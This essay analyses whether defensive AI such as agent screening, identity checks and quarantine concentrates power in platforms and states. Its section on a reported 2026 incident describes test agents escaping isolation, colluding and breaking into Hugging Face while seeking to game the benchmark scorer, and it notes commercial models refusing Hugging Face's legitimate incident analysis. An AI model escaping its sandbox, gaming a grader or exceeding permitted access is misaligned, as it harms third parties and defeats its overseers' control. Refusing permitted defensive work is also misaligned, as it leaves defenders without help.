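# Whether defensive AI concentrates power in the platforms and states that run it

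## What defensive AI does and how it can give its operators power

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from earlier software in two ways. Agents interact directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site, while a chatbot interacts only with its user. Agents can also follow loose instructions, unlike a program written for one fixed job. The same abilities are useful for scams and for disrupting online services, both of which the paper lists as risks.

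Defensive AI means AI systems used to detect, block, contain or repair harm, including harm from other AI agents. The operator of a defence is the company or public body that runs it and sets its rules. Operators have to decide which agents count as harmful, and those decisions also affect harmless agents and the people who sent them. A defence has to be able to turn agents away, so its operator always has some power over them. It is an open question how much of this power ends up with a few companies and governments, and what limits their use of it.

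### Four defences and who runs them

Agent screening sorts automated visitors into those an operator lets in, challenges or blocks. Arkose Labs, a security vendor, sells software that lets a business list the steps its customers go through (sign-up, login, checkout, moving money) and choose "allow", "monitor" or "block" for agents at each one, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026).

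Identity requirements make an AI agent prove which agent it is, who built it or whom it acts for. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's identity to a car's number plate, which a registry can link to a driver even though it doesn't show the driver's name. They also describe certificates that confirm an agent's properties, such as the tools it can use, and that the issuer can revoke.

A verified agent can still be refused access. Cloudflare, an infrastructure company whose network sits between websites and their visitors, used to admit every bot whose identity it had verified. Under rules it announced in July 2026, verification only confirms identity, and access depends on the bot's category and the site owner's policy (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules*, 2026).

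Quarantine partly or fully cuts an agent or a model off from networks, accounts, tools or computing power. It can be used before any harm occurs, as when OpenAI runs tests in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that limit what code a model can run and what it can reach. It can also be used afterwards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI quarantined the weights of one of its own models, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Weights are the trained parameters a model needs to run.

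Defenders also use strong AI models to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers get to them, but the same skill helps attackers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built on real software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, turned 157 of those flaws into working attacks. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. Releasing a powerful model only to users approved by its developer or a government is called gated access.

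Several kinds of organization operate defensive AI. Websites and platforms screen their own visitors. In Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says that Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase lock AI agents out. His company sells a credential that proves its holder is human, so he has an interest in saying that sites block agents. Infrastructure companies such as Cloudflare screen visitors and check identities for many sites at once. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, decide who may use them, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

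Finally, governments can shut off a model altogether. Willison mentions in passing that the US government banned Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, in June 2026. The ban either ended quickly or did not cover everyone, because on 22 July Willison was trying to get Fable to proofread his post.

### The powers to exclude, observe and disable

Running a defence can give its operator the power to exclude, to observe and to disable. Excluding means refusing an agent entry to a site, service or market. Observing means seeing which agents do what, and sometimes for whom. Disabling means stopping an agent or model from working at all, wherever it is.

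A website that blocks an AI agent can also shut out users who did nothing wrong. Biometric Update describes an example from Cloudflare in which a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. One client uses her to guess passwords at a bank. The bank sees only Ezra, so it bans her, and the other three clients lose access too. A website is in the same position when an AI agent has many users.

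An operator can also exclude visitors it doesn't suspect of harm. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new domains has been to block agents on pages that carry ads, and PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* confirms that the blocking has begun. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* defines the agent category as "automated activity acting in real time on a person's behalf", which includes an assistant comparing prices for a shopper. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) presents the option as a way to protect pages that earn advertising money. Publishers have a legitimate interest in doing so, but it means that the same kind of technology that stops attacks also stops visitors who are only unprofitable.

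An operator has to observe visitors to screen them, so it can monitor them with little extra effort. Cloudflare's November announcement, *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), offers site owners "visibility and control" over personal agents. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare's customers can now see each visiting agent's request volumes, the paths it takes and the errors it meets. Arkose says it is going further by introducing an identifier that stays with an agent when the agent changes networks, moves to a new version or appears across many accounts, Help Net Security reports. If an agent works for one person, a lasting record of where it went is nearly a record of what that person used it for.

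The power to disable an agent is rarer, and it belongs fully only to whoever controls the model or the computers running it. Revoking a credential can have nearly the same effect. Help Net Security notes that Cloudflare may strip a bot of its "Verified" status if the bot ignores a site's stated preferences about the use of its content. Losing a credential that one site requires would be an inconvenience, but an agent that lost one required by most sites would have almost nowhere left to work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends treating an agent's authorisation as something that others can withdraw as its behaviour changes.

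There is a good safety argument for such controls. Chan and colleagues point out that restricting what an agent can interact with limits the damage it can do. But the restriction works just as well on a harmless agent, so an operator cannot provide the protection without also holding that power. The conditions under which operators hold it therefore need attention.

### When a power is concentrated

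Many people and firms hold small powers to exclude, and nobody much minds. Three tests help to tell when such a power has become concentrated:

1. Can those affected go elsewhere? If they cannot easily get around a refusal, the operator is a gatekeeper.
2. Can they appeal, meaning that someone with authority to reverse the decision will hear them and give reasons?
3. Does anyone outside check the operator, with enough access to find out whether it applies its rules as it claims to?

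A shop that blocks one shopping agent has some power, but not much, because the shopper can use a different agent, open the shop's page by hand or buy from a competitor. The only appeal may be an email to customer service, but the stakes are low, and no outside body needs to review one shop's list of blocked agents.

A network provider could block the same agent on every site it serves. For Cloudflare, the number of sites is uncertain. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, a post on a personal website, reports that the company serves more than 20% of the web, though this figure warrants some caution. On the day the September rules took effect, Lacsina wrote of millions of sites in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*. The default on agents applies to new domains, so it will reach that many sites gradually, if at all.

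The agent's maker can no longer switch to another provider, because the websites choose the provider. The shopper loses the use of the agent but can still open each page by hand. Site owners keep the most freedom. Cloudflare has a setting that lets them block agents everywhere, block them only on pages with ads, or let them in, so an owner who dislikes the provider's judgement can overrule it. Millions of separate owners therefore formally hold the decision, but in practice the provider decides for all those who never look at the setting.

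The makers and users of blocked agents have few ways to contest or check how those agents were classified. An agent's maker can apply to join Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents, which has more than 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update, but a listing no longer guarantees access to websites. In July, Help Net Security reported that Cloudflare planned to make verification more transparent and build tools to help makers manage how it classifies their bots. Cloudflare's searchable database of classifications is a feature for the enterprise bot-management customers who do the blocking. Arkose's new audit trail, which records how it classified each session and when its signals changed, also goes to the business that bought the product.

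A shop can still do harm as an operator, though. A seller who cannot afford to leave Amazon, or a customer whose savings are in a bank that refuses agents, fares worse on the first test than somebody turned away by a minor network. The tests concern the position of the people affected, which is hard to judge from the type of operator.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted company data showing that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages and humans 42.6%. He had not expected bots to overtake humans until 2027. The count includes all bots, including search engine crawlers, so the share made by AI agents is smaller, though it is not known by how much.

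Sources also disagree about how many people use agents. Observer says consumer adoption is in its infancy. Biometric Update, in the same month, reports that millions of consumers took up personal agents within weeks, and cites a poll of 2,026 American adults in which 68% used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. The pollster, SEON, sells fraud prevention, and respondents may well have counted ordinary chatbots as agents. The growth in use is clearer than its current level. Websites that could once ignore agents now need some policy on them, and most will not write their own.

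AI traffic was already a concern for publishers, shops and banks. In July 2026 it also became a security matter, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the attack grew out of an effort to cheat on the test, and that the agents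 were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked. No human directed the attack, and OpenAI found that it did not improve the agents' scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says none of its customer data was affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models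 were breaking out of their test environments.

Defensive AI did much of the work on the victim's side. Hugging Face says that AI-assisted monitoring alerted it to the intrusion and that AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days, although the commercial models it tried first refused the task. The company then closed the security holes, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. All of this falls under the power to exclude. Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source, and when it disclosed the intrusion it did not know whose they were.

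OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began, and the company started shutting down the test runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the gap in its defences came from where OpenAI had chosen to turn them on, and nobody outside the company could make or see that choice.

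OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. It has promised tighter isolation and much more automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. Lawmakers then introduced bills on who may shut such agents down. Observer writes that private defenders still have no industry-wide answer to swarms of malicious agents, and it sees an opening for Cloudflare to become one of the main vendors providing one.

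The incident was also a practical test of outside scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI released a 37-page account on 26 August, and that METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, and it could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It says that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the analysis's conclusions.

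That is far more access than the maker of a blocked shopping agent can expect from a network provider. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they said theirs was incomplete. But because access was by invitation, METR worried that its report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. It acknowledges that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

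## Why defence against harmful agents tends to centralise

METR needed OpenAI's invitation because OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done and written to one another. In defence, whoever sees most of an attack is often best placed to stop it, so everyone else comes to depend on them. Cost, fear of blame and shared lists of approved agents also tend to centralise defence. All of this can happen even if nobody wants more power.

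### The advantage of seeing more attacks

A defender usually has to see an attack several times before it can tell the attack from ordinary traffic and write a rule against it. Suppose an attacker makes L attempts a day to find a way into systems across the internet, and a defender sees a share s of them. The defender then sees L × s attempts a day, so it needs k/(L × s) days on average to see k of them.

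Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 probes a day and a defender must see 20 of them to recognise the attack (both numbers are invented for illustration). A large network that sees 20% of the probes collects 200 a day and reaches 20 in 2.4 hours, when the attacker has made 100 probes. A small defender that sees 0.1% collects one a day and needs 20 days, by which time the attacker has made 20,000.

If 200 small defenders each see a different 0.1% and pool their data, together they see 20% and also need 2.4 hours. A large pool of data is therefore an advantage, but it doesn't have to belong to a large company. Members could share sightings and still decide for themselves whom to block. Somebody has to run the pool, though, and choose who may join and which reports to believe.

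The gain from further growth also shrinks quickly. A defender that grows from seeing 0.1% of the probes to 2% cuts the time it needs from 20 days to one, and growing to 20% saves less than one more day. Unless a single day of attacks does great damage, a medium-sized defender gets most of the benefit of size.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- Attackers don't spread their probes evenly. If one goes after a single hospital, the hospital may see everything and the large network nothing.
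- Sightings differ in value, and a defender may not recognise that 20 of them belong together. An attacker who changes methods makes old sightings less useful.
- Pools have frictions. Competitors hesitate to share, privacy law may forbid it, reports arrive late, and some members take data without giving any.
- Errors travel as fast as warnings. If one member reports a harmless agent as an attacker, all 200 may block it.

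The last omission matters most for the distribution of power, because it applies to a co-operative pool as much as to a company. A harmless agent or person that a small defender wrongly treats as harmful loses access to one site, but can lose access to hundreds if defenders share the false positive.

### Approved lists, blame and cost

A site that uses an allowlist, a list of approved agents, blocks or distrusts any agent not on it. Sites prefer a list that already covers most of the agents their visitors use. Agent makers apply first to the list that most sites consult, and may skip lists that few sites use. Each new site therefore makes the leading list more attractive to agent makers, and each new agent makes it more attractive to sites. A rival list would start with no sites or agents, even if its rules were fairer.

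The same effect can arise among agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents that hold a credential, which would reward good conduct without a central authority ordering it. But each user who does this puts agents without the credential at a greater disadvantage, which gives the issuer more power.

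Kapoor and colleagues also want clearinghouses, services that would secure transactions between agents and watch for fraud. They argue in a footnote that these would not become the new platforms, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. I don't think that settles it, because an organisation with a single function is still a gatekeeper if every agent needs it. Several clearinghouses that accept one another's credentials would be a better safeguard.

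Managers who choose a defence have to explain the visible damage when it misses an attack, but they may never hear about the harmless agents it blocks, because the users usually give up. They therefore have reason to block too much. They also have reason to hire the provider that everyone else uses, since few people will blame them for a failure that hit the whole industry.

There is little direct evidence for the blame argument, but *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities' reliance on outside computing companies, describes a similar case. Around 2019 the Dutch justice ministry told parliament in a letter that negotiation had resolved privacy concerns about Microsoft's cloud products. Eindhoven University of Technology cited the letter as a reason it could now move its email to Microsoft. The concern was privacy rather than attack, but a statement from an outside authority had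 made the choice easier to defend.

Cost is the simplest pressure towards centralisation. Defending a site involves watching for attacks at night, updating the rules and paying for the machines, and much of this costs about the same for one site as for a thousand. A provider can divide the cost among its customers. If screening comes to require running strong AI models on every visit, the cost will grow, and so will the advantage of sharing it.

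### What happened to email

Email is a useful precedent because anyone may run a mail server and spam filters automatically screen messages from strangers. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) measured who receives mail for 93,538 popular internet domains at nine points between June 2017 and June 2021. Every domain that accepts mail publishes a record naming the server that receives it. But a company can give a Google server a name under its own domain, so the study also checked how each server identified itself and which security certificate it presented.

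| Share of popular domains | June 2017 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Five largest companies together | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| Domains running their own server | 11.7% | 7.9% |

More than a quarter of the domains that gave up their own mail server moved to Google or Microsoft, more than moved to the rest of the top 100 providers combined. Google and Microsoft also gained share among 580,537 randomly chosen .com domains. The largest mail provider in that sample was GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, which had 29% of the domains but was losing share.

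Filtering grew while email concentrated, but this doesn't show that filtering caused the concentration. Google and Microsoft sell calendars, storage and document editing along with mail, and a firm may switch for any of these. Proofpoint and Mimecast are better evidence that filtering attracts customers, because they sell email security and don't host mailboxes. They receive a customer's incoming mail, remove spam and fraud, and forward the rest, so the customer doesn't have to buy and manage a filtering machine. Both firms gained share over the four years and were among the five largest by 2021, though together they handled only about 5% of the popular domains.

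Liu and colleagues could see only the first server that a message reaches, so they could not tell whether some customers of a security company still kept their mailboxes on their own machines. The first server matters most for the question of power, because its operator decides which messages go any further.

Universities offer a rough comparison because they do similar work in countries that made different choices about email. According to *Heads in the Clouds*, five companies handled incoming mail for 78% of American research universities in 2020. In June 2021, cloud email providers served 68% of British universities and 53% of Dutch ones, but 8% of French universities and 2.5% (two institutions) of German ones. The study's figures are meant as lower bounds and may miss some providers, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

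Spam reaches German universities too, so the threat alone didn't force them to hand their mail to a few companies. Law, budgets, habit and existing computer departments may all have played a part, but the study can't separate their effects. It also doesn't compare how well the German filters worked, so it doesn't show how much protection, if any, the universities gave up by staying independent. Neither study followed similar organisations through a surge in attacks to see whether those hit hardest were more likely to switch, which would be a proper test of cause.

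Outsourcing email filtering shifted decisions about which messages to block from institutions to their mail providers. *Heads in the Clouds* notes that large providers' strict rules can produce false positives, so a university that uses one may give up the decision about which messages reach its staff and students. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, complained in 2021 that Microsoft's filter determined which emails members saw and that they couldn't turn it off.

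Organisations that run security equipment on their own premises may still send their data elsewhere. The study found signs that 19 American universities used an on-premises Proofpoint device. The device uploads messages and attachments to the company for analysis.

### Protection against traffic floods

A distributed denial-of-service attack, or traffic flood, sends a site more requests than its servers or connection can handle. The main defence is enough spare capacity to absorb the flood while filtering it. Few sites can afford to keep that much idle, but a provider can use the same reserve for whichever customer is under attack. Sites that buy this protection route their visitors through the provider's network, so the provider can see those visitors and block them.

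The need to absorb traffic floods is a stronger reason to rely on large operators than the need to share threat data. Small sites can email each other lists of suspicious addresses, but to pool their bandwidth they would, in effect, have to build a shared network.

Measurements of web hosting are indirect evidence of how much sites rely on such networks. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) examined the front pages of 10,000 popular sites. Of the 8,611 that loaded and used outside content such as images and scripts, more than 64% fetched most of it from one of five companies: Cloudflare, Amazon, Akamai, Fastly and Google. All five sell flood protection, but sites may also choose them for speed, storage or low prices, and the figures don't distinguish between these reasons.

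A second set of measurements found that web hosting was already concentrated, but in most places was not becoming much more so. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) counted domains by their ending, such as .ca for Canada, and found that the five largest hosting networks held between 37% and 73% of them, depending on the ending. For most endings that share had stayed fairly stable, though Denmark's rose from 53% to 63% in five years. If floods pushed sites towards large networks, much of the push may have come before the measurements began, or other forces may have offset it.

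Both precedents are consistent with the claim that defence encourages concentration, but neither proves it. They also predate AI agents, which may strengthen or weaken the economic pressure to centralise.

### Competing predictions about who ends up in control

Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he considers a discovery that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction with materials found everywhere. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. By that he means a world where states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no one can reliably enforce co-operation between states, and people have widely varying motives.

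Threats of punishment wouldn't be enough in such a world. Bostrom, a philosopher, finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use the weapon whatever the penalty, and one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. States would need what he calls preventive policing, meaning surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

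He also describes narrower controls. For example, only a few closely monitored companies could buy DNA synthesis machines, and they would make DNA to order. Gated access to a powerful AI model works in much the same way.

Bostrom doesn't recommend the tag. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, gives no overall verdict on surveillance, and warns that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

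Bostrom's argument also sets a high threshold for devastation, which he defines as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Password guessing and the Hugging Face intrusion fall far below that threshold. Anyone who uses his argument to justify strict agent screening has to show that agents could plausibly cause harm on that scale and that screening would stop it.

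One part of his reasoning also applies to smaller harms, and it again involves fear of blame, this time from the whole public. After the destruction of a few great cities, he expects the public to strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He thinks that without such clear warnings, the will to act may never appear.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, cites the freedom tag as an example of what to avoid. His alternative is "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He introduced it in a 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and he prefers those that don't give more power to a central authority.

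Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that decentralised and democratic societies do well where defence is easy. If attack is easy, he expects either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently. He shares Bostrom's worry that easy attack leads to central control, but they respond to it differently. Bostrom allows that a protective technology might end a period of danger, but he plans for the case in which none exists. Buterin wants to build the protective technology first, partly because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid was airborne.

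His most vivid examples are pocket air testers and open-source vaccines, which work well when many people make or use them independently. Agent screening may not, because a defender working alone misses so much.

Buterin takes seriously an objection from AI safety researchers that strong AI may arrive within a few years, before anyone has built enough of these defences. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm. Liability would give every owner a reason to improve security, but it could also push small owners towards the biggest security provider, since they would fear a lawsuit as well as an attack.

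If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed a weekly authorisation. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't single out one user. Even this committed decentraliser therefore accepts a central switch.

Commercial motives would push towards control even if agents posed no security risk. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Have to Attack AI Agents*, study companies such as Google, Amazon and Booking.com, which bring many services together and earn money by steering users' attention. They argue that such a company is a gatekeeper because it controls what users see and it alone holds the data on what they do. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest flight skips the adverts, weakening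 the company's control over what users see and its exclusive hold on their data.

They consider three ways a platform can respond to outside agents. It can build its own agent, but Amazon's only shops and can't plan a whole trip. It can charge for access through its API, the channel it provides for other software, but agents that use the ordinary web page wouldn't pay. That leaves actively interfering with outside agents, which they expect platforms to do. They call this a forecast and say they don't endorse it.

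Lin and colleagues consider two objections to their argument. Platforms may be protected by the customer data they hold, or they may share revenue with agents so that both gain. They reply that only one intermediary can deal directly with the user, so the contest is zero-sum. Their argument depends on this claim, which they mostly assert. Shoppers already use several apps and search engines, and may use several agents. The evidence that agents are displacing platforms is also weak. Google's share of search fell below 90% for the first time since 2015, but this could have other causes. Platforms might also be able to protect their advertising income by blocking agents, as Cloudflare now does by default on some pages, rather than attacking them.

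The same theory predicts that an agent replacing a platform would be just as much a gatekeeper. It would choose which sellers a user sees, collect the data and charge for placement. A company could therefore defend its site against agents and still run a gatekeeping agent of its own.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents", which serve the company that controls them, from "agent advocates", which users control and which act only in users' interests. Platform agents are the likely default because the big companies already have the users and the data, and have billions of dollars to recover. An agent that has learned a person's habits over several years would also be hard to leave. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* shares the concern and recommends that AI agents doing the work of human agents should owe users the same legal duties of loyalty.

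To make advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and open models, common technical standards, and competition rules that could stop platforms from blocking agents. They concede that a decentralised agent economy would be riskier, that earlier attempts to decentralise technology often failed, and that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal.

Their proposed ban on blocking can't cover harmful agents, so they suggest allowing access for "appropriately authorized" agents and using "defensive agents" to intercept the rest. Whoever does the authorising and intercepting would hold much of the power that the proposal is meant to take from platforms.

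Each of these accounts can explain a market with a few large operators, so finding such a market wouldn't distinguish between them. They differ in what else we should see in that market.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Visible disasters win support for much wider surveillance and more false positives | Serious incidents lead only to narrow or short-lived controls |
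| Buterin | Control gathers where attack is easier than defence, and spreads where small defenders have good tools | Small defenders get good tools and still hand control to large operators |
| Lin and colleagues | Platforms obstruct harmless outside agents and favour their own, and successful agents become gatekeepers in turn | Platforms admit outside agents on the same terms as their own |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Without new rules, existing or aspiring platforms run most people's agents | User-controlled agents win many users without public help |

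## How sites and security firms decide which agents get in

Screening software scores each visitor using signals it collects, then applies a rule that lets the visitor in, sets a challenge or blocks the visit. If the site owner hasn't written a rule, the security company's default applies.

### Signals, scores and rules

A site first sees the visitor's internet address and user-agent string, a line of text in which the visitor's software identifies itself. Any program can call itself Chrome, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* points out, so sites also look at behaviour, such as how the cursor moves. Cloudflare offers a simulation that shows people whether its system would classify their own cursor movements as a human's or a bot's.

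Personal agents fit badly into this scheme, according to Brent Maynard of Akamai, an infrastructure company that competes with Cloudflare. Search engines wanted sites to recognise their crawlers, so they published the crawlers' names and addresses. Personal agents work through an ordinary browser, clicking and filling in forms as a person would. The server receives the browser's name, but the behaviour looks automated. An agent buying trainers for a customer can look much the same as a reseller's bot buying up the stock.

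A security company combines the signals into a number. Cloudflare's bot score runs from 1 to 99, and a low score means the visitor is probably automated. It doesn't measure whether the visitor is harmful. That hardly mattered when nearly all unannounced automation was unwelcome. But a shopper's agent is automated and harmless, so a site that blocks visitors with low scores would turn it away even if the scores were always accurate.

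The rule then assigns an action to the score. One possible action is a challenge, which requires the visitor to prove it is human, for instance by solving a small puzzle called a CAPTCHA. This is a nuisance for a person, but an agent may have to stop until its user returns.

Site owners can set different rules for different pages. The retail group Tapestry lets agents browse its brands' sites but not buy, mainly because it fears fraudulent purchases, according to ynet's *המרד נגד ה-AI*. Maynard recommends a similar split, letting agents browse freely but scoring every checkout attempt for risk. His company sells the tools for this, but the recommendation makes sense anyway, since an agent reading a catalogue can do much less damage than one spending money.

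Site owners can also choose to monitor agents without restricting them. Cloudflare says that Precursor, one of its detection systems, has a monitor mode in which its findings don't affect the score. Monitoring used to be the norm. Akamai reported in July 2026 that commerce companies had put more than 90% of AI bot activity in a monitor-only category and let through about three-quarters of the rest without restriction. They therefore restricted at most about 2.5% of it, so the refusals of autumn 2026 were a sharp change.

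### Why most blocks can hit harmless agents

Suppose that 1,000,000 agent visits reach a site and 1% of them are harmful. The screening catches 95% of the harmful visits and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, and the site blocks everything it flags. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

- Harmful visits blocked: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Harmless visits blocked: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800
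- All blocks: 9,500 + 19,800 = 29,300
- Share of blocks that hit harmless agents: 19,800 / 29,300 ≈ 68%

Screening that is right about 98% of harmless visits still produces two mistaken blocks for every correct one, because harmless visits outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. In general, if p is the share of visits that are harmful, c the share of harmful visits caught and f the share of harmless visits flagged, the mistaken share of blocks is (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pc]. The result depends heavily on p and f:

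| Harmful share of visits | Harmless visits flagged | Share of blocks that hit harmless agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 95% |
| 1% | 2% | 68% |
| 10% | 2% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 17% |

The catch rate is 95% in every row. A site usually can't tell which row describes it, because it rarely learns which of its blocks were mistakes.

Screening may still be worthwhile even if 68% of the visits it refuses are harmless, since it turns away only about two harmless visits for each harmful one it stops. Refusing every agent is much harder to justify. It would stop the remaining 500 harmful visits but turn away another 970,200 harmless ones, or about 1,940 for each extra harmful visit stopped. A bank could perhaps defend that ratio on the page where customers transfer money, but a shop would struggle to defend it for its whole site.

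The calculation also spreads errors evenly across agents, which real filters probably don't. A filter that misclassifies a little-known agent is likely to do so on every visit, so that agent's users lose access to the site completely while users of a well-known agent notice nothing.

Security filters can block agents that a site means to admit, as Walmart and Zillow showed in autumn 2026. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September and signed up Walmart as a retail partner. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Muse then ran into Walmart's human-verification checks, which Walmart says were never intended to stop it. The property site Zillow has acknowledged that its defences against bulk copying sometimes block agents it otherwise permits. Both companies had a security reason for their filters, and at least Walmart also had a commercial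 reason to let the agent in.

In VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, explains that sites set up safeguards against bots that try to defraud or hack them, and that personal agents trigger the same safeguards. A user whose agent fails at the checkout can't tell an accidental block from a deliberate ban. Meta had a partner at Walmart to call, but a small agent maker with no such contract has to find out for itself why its agent keeps failing.

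Tor users had the same problem long before AI agents existed. Tor is a network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. A website sees only the address of the last computer, called the exit, which many people share. *Do You See What I See?*, a paper by Khattak and colleagues for the 2016 NDSS security conference, compared loading the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every Tor exit with loading them over ordinary connections. It found that 3.67% of the sites blocked Tor users. Some sites did so deliberately, while others used automatic filters that responded to one person's misbehaviour by blocking everyone on the same exit.

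The figure covers only home pages, so it misses sites that let Tor users in but then stopped them from logging in or posting. It also dates from a time when few people used AI agents, and it doesn't measure how often today's filters err. But agents that run in a company's cloud may share IP addresses much as Tor users do, and one user's bad behavior may hurt the reputation of the others.

### Cloudflare's defaults

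Cloudflare's default of 15 September 2026 blocks agents from pages with ads on newly added domains. Cloudflare (2026) reasons that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page, so the default doesn't rest on security. It keeps out bots that may get in the way of human attention but still allows search crawlers, because they tend to send visitors back. Cloudflare puts checkout actions in a separate category, so the default restricts an agent that compares products more than one that buys them.

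Makers of large crawlers had more say over the rules than makers of small ones. In July Cloudflare announced that it would block crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training wherever a customer had refused training, and it named Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers as examples. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by late August the target was "opaque" crawlers. Cloudflare describes a new "Accountable" designation as part of a model it shares with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Small operators get a page where they can submit a bot, track its application and declare how it uses content. Being able to track an application helps with appeals, but Cloudflare still judges it.

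Cloudflare also has a growing financial interest in who pays for access. It is testing one product that lets sites charge agents for access and another that bills AI companies for using publishers' content. Cloudflare would then both set the default block and sell access past it. In *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (2025), Luke Hogg and Tim Hwang of the Foundation for American Innovation object that one company updates the list of AI bots on its own authority, with little transparency, and could list a rival of one of its partners. They describe this as a risk and don't report a case of it.

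Some of their figures make Cloudflare look larger than it is. They write that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare for bot detection, but they also put its share of all websites at roughly 20%. The 82% probably refers only to sites whose bot-protection supplier is known. The 20% is still enough for their argument, and Cloudflare makes a similar point when it calls the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".

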